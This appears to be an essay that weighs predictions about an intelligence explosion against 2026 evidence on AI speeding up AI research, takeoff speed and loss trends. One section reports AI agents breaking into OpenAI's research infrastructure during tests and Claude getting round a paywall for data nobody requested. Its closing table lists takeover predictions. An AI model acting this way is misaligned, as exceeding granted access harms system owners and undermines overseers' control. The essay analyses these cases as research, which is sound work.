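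Even if the tasks Claude leads, Anthropic's 26 percent, took no human time, people would still need 74 percent of the original time for the rest of the work, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require something else, such as AI assistance with the tasks that people still lead.

METR's estimate comes closest to measuring progress itself. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and reasonable changes to the analysis move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the change was not caused by faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR tentatively attributed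 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone sped up development about 1.7 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

More's point about bottlenecks helps explain why overall progress speeds up less than the people doing the work. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, but Redwood thought that estimate was far too high.

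### Whether feedback caused the speed-up

If AI progress jumps above its trend when machines start to do research, that would favour Yudkowsky's account over the strong form of Kurzweil's. Anthropic's models have made such a jump, but automated research may not be the cause. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's earlier speed-up was about as large and came when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company got a single speed-up from the same invention, and there is no reason to expect another doubling soon.

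The shape of Anthropic's graph does not settle the matter, because two different descriptions fit it about equally well. METR describes a single change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redraws the graph as a sudden jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. The user also notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest.

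Both explanations make a speed-up likely, so observing a speed-up is only modest evidence for feedback, with a likelihood ratio probably nearer 2 than 10. METR saw evidence that the public has not, and someone who trusts its judgement should use a higher ratio. In either case, Hanson's argument that harder problems cancel out the help engineers get from better tools is somewhat weaker, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute.

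### How fast a takeoff could be

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, analyses what would happen after AI takes over the research entirely. It divides Good's loop into three: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots' help, build more chips. Each loop has its own delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, replacing the stock of chips with better ones takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

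Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the output. The same condition, in a different form, determined the outcome in Yudkowsky's example of computers designing computers. For software, one estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of output takes about 1.8 times as much effort as the last, just under the limit of 2 at which progress stops accelerating.

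Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of about 10<sup>13</sup>, or 43 doublings, before reaching physical limits. The table shows how long that would take if AI did all the work and the first doubling took three months. It leaves out the time needed to train each new model, so the times in the faster cases are too short.

| Doublings of output per doubling of effort | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for all 43 |
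|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Never in practice; the fifth alone takes 16 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2.3 years |
| 3.6 | 39 percent shorter | 8 months |

These are roughly a fizzle, a soft takeoff and a hard takeoff, and the cited range includes all three. Davidson and colleagues gave about even odds that the software loop would accelerate by itself. They put the chance at 75 percent if AI also designs the chips and 90 percent if it builds them too, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. If the software loop failed, an explosion could therefore still happen, but it would be slower and would spread the gains among more companies and countries.

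In *Updates from METR report*, published in November 2026, Davidson (2026) went through the loop again in light of METR's findings. He now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour produces much extra progress when researchers are short of computing power for experiments. Anthropic's speed-up counts against the most extreme view, that more labour barely helps, but it cannot show whether computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

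Speaking in November 2026 in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Davidson may disagree less than they seem to, because Davidson's even odds applied only if AI had already taken over the research. Someone who accepts those odds and sees a 40 percent chance of that happening before 2029 should give Erdil's event at most a 20 percent chance.

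In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson repeated his main objection, that a single system is unlikely to shoot ahead of everyone else because innovation usually comes in many small steps across many firms. The industry so far looks more like his picture than Yudkowsky's. But he also expected in 2008 that human-level AI was many decades away, and that looks much less likely to be right.

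Hanson based his prediction on world output, which shows no new growth mode. It still grows by roughly 3 percent a year, doubling in about 23 years. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world output. Hanson expected a new mode to start in a small sector, so this hardly counts against him. It moderately supports More's account, since AI's abilities have grown much faster than their effect on the economy.

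### A steady trend that changed pace

A pretrained model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers like it because it changes smoothly and does not depend on which exam questions are chosen. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2 percent a year before the change and 14 percent a year after it.

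More than three years of orderly data showed no sign of the coming break. A forecaster who extended the old line for nine months past the break would have expected a fall of about 0.017, but the fall on the new line was about 0.117.

The timing is consistent with AI having begun to speed up AI development, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's agent Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI may therefore have helped sustain the new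 pace, but its contribution to the later model cannot explain why the pace changed in February.

Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text while they work on an answer. Loss also covers only the first stage of training, so it does not capture whatever reinforcement learning adds.

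Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for changes of pace more systematically. It fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. This method is better than judging curves by their fit to past data, as Kurzweil and Modis tended to do, but it detects a change only after it has begun.

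The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Models scored about 20 percent in 2024 and nearly the maximum fifteen months later. A graph of those scores would flatten near the maximum even if the models were improving faster than ever.

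Kurzweil's confidence in long, smooth curves is now somewhat less credible. His own curve tracked the price of computing, not progress in software, but he used it to date events that depend on software, and the software trends have changed pace at least twice in three years. His rivals gain less credibility than he loses, because none of them predicted a break at this point.

### Behaviour the builders did not foresee

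On 19 July 2026, during tests called ExploitGym, AI agents broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI discovered this the next day and shut down the service that its training ran on. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Bot Mutiny also reports a milder case at Anthropic. While working on an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. The counts were totals, and Anthropic says Claude did not see any individual voter's records.

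Both companies knew that models could do this sort of thing, and OpenAI was testing for hacking ability at the time, but neither knew that these models would do it on these occasions. Their knowledge is like the poor chess player's knowledge of Kasparov, with the important difference that the player is sure what Kasparov wants.

A plausible cause is the one Yudkowsky described with his example of smiling faces. "Finish the task" and "finish the task by means people would accept" lead to the same behaviour in most training exercises, so one cannot tell from success in training which rule a model has learned. The cases are evidence against Bostrom's 1998 assumption that a machine with unintended values would be an exception, and against the view that builders determine the outcome by deciding what they want. This evidence is only moderate, because the same models do what people intend most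 of the time, and a lapse of this kind may come from poor judgement instead of a wrong goal.

Yudkowsky's 2005 standard, a model of the AI that assigns essentially all its probability to good outcomes, is far out of reach for a trained network. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to let AI improve itself fully and safely. Builders may not need to meet that standard in a slow takeoff, where people can learn from machines that are strong enough to do harm but too weak to take over. That describes July 2026 quite well. OpenAI noticed the breach within a day and changed its security. This shows that people can correct AI systems when they catch them, but it is little evidence that they could correct a system that can evade detection.

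### Predictions still without a test

The group's boldest claims are about what would happen if a superintelligence were built, and none has been. Today's systems offer indirect evidence on some of these claims, but only if superintelligences would resemble current AI in the relevant way, which Yudkowsky would deny.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Vastly superhuman AI follows human-level AI within weeks or months | Vinge and Yudkowsky, as a possibility or an expectation | How fast AI improves once it needs no human researchers |
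| One system gets too far ahead for anyone to stop it | Yudkowsky | Whether the leader's advantage grows after that point |
| A superintelligence keeps its original goals | Bostrom, and Yudkowsky after 2002 | Whether an AI that is free to rewrite itself still pursues them many versions later |
| The world economy doubles within weeks | Hanson | Whether a small sector grows that fast without slowing as it gets bigger |
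| Progress after superhuman minds is much harder to understand | Vinge | Whether people's forecasts get worse once such minds are at work |
| Society takes years or decades to change after superintelligence arrives | More | How soon medicine, industry and government look different |
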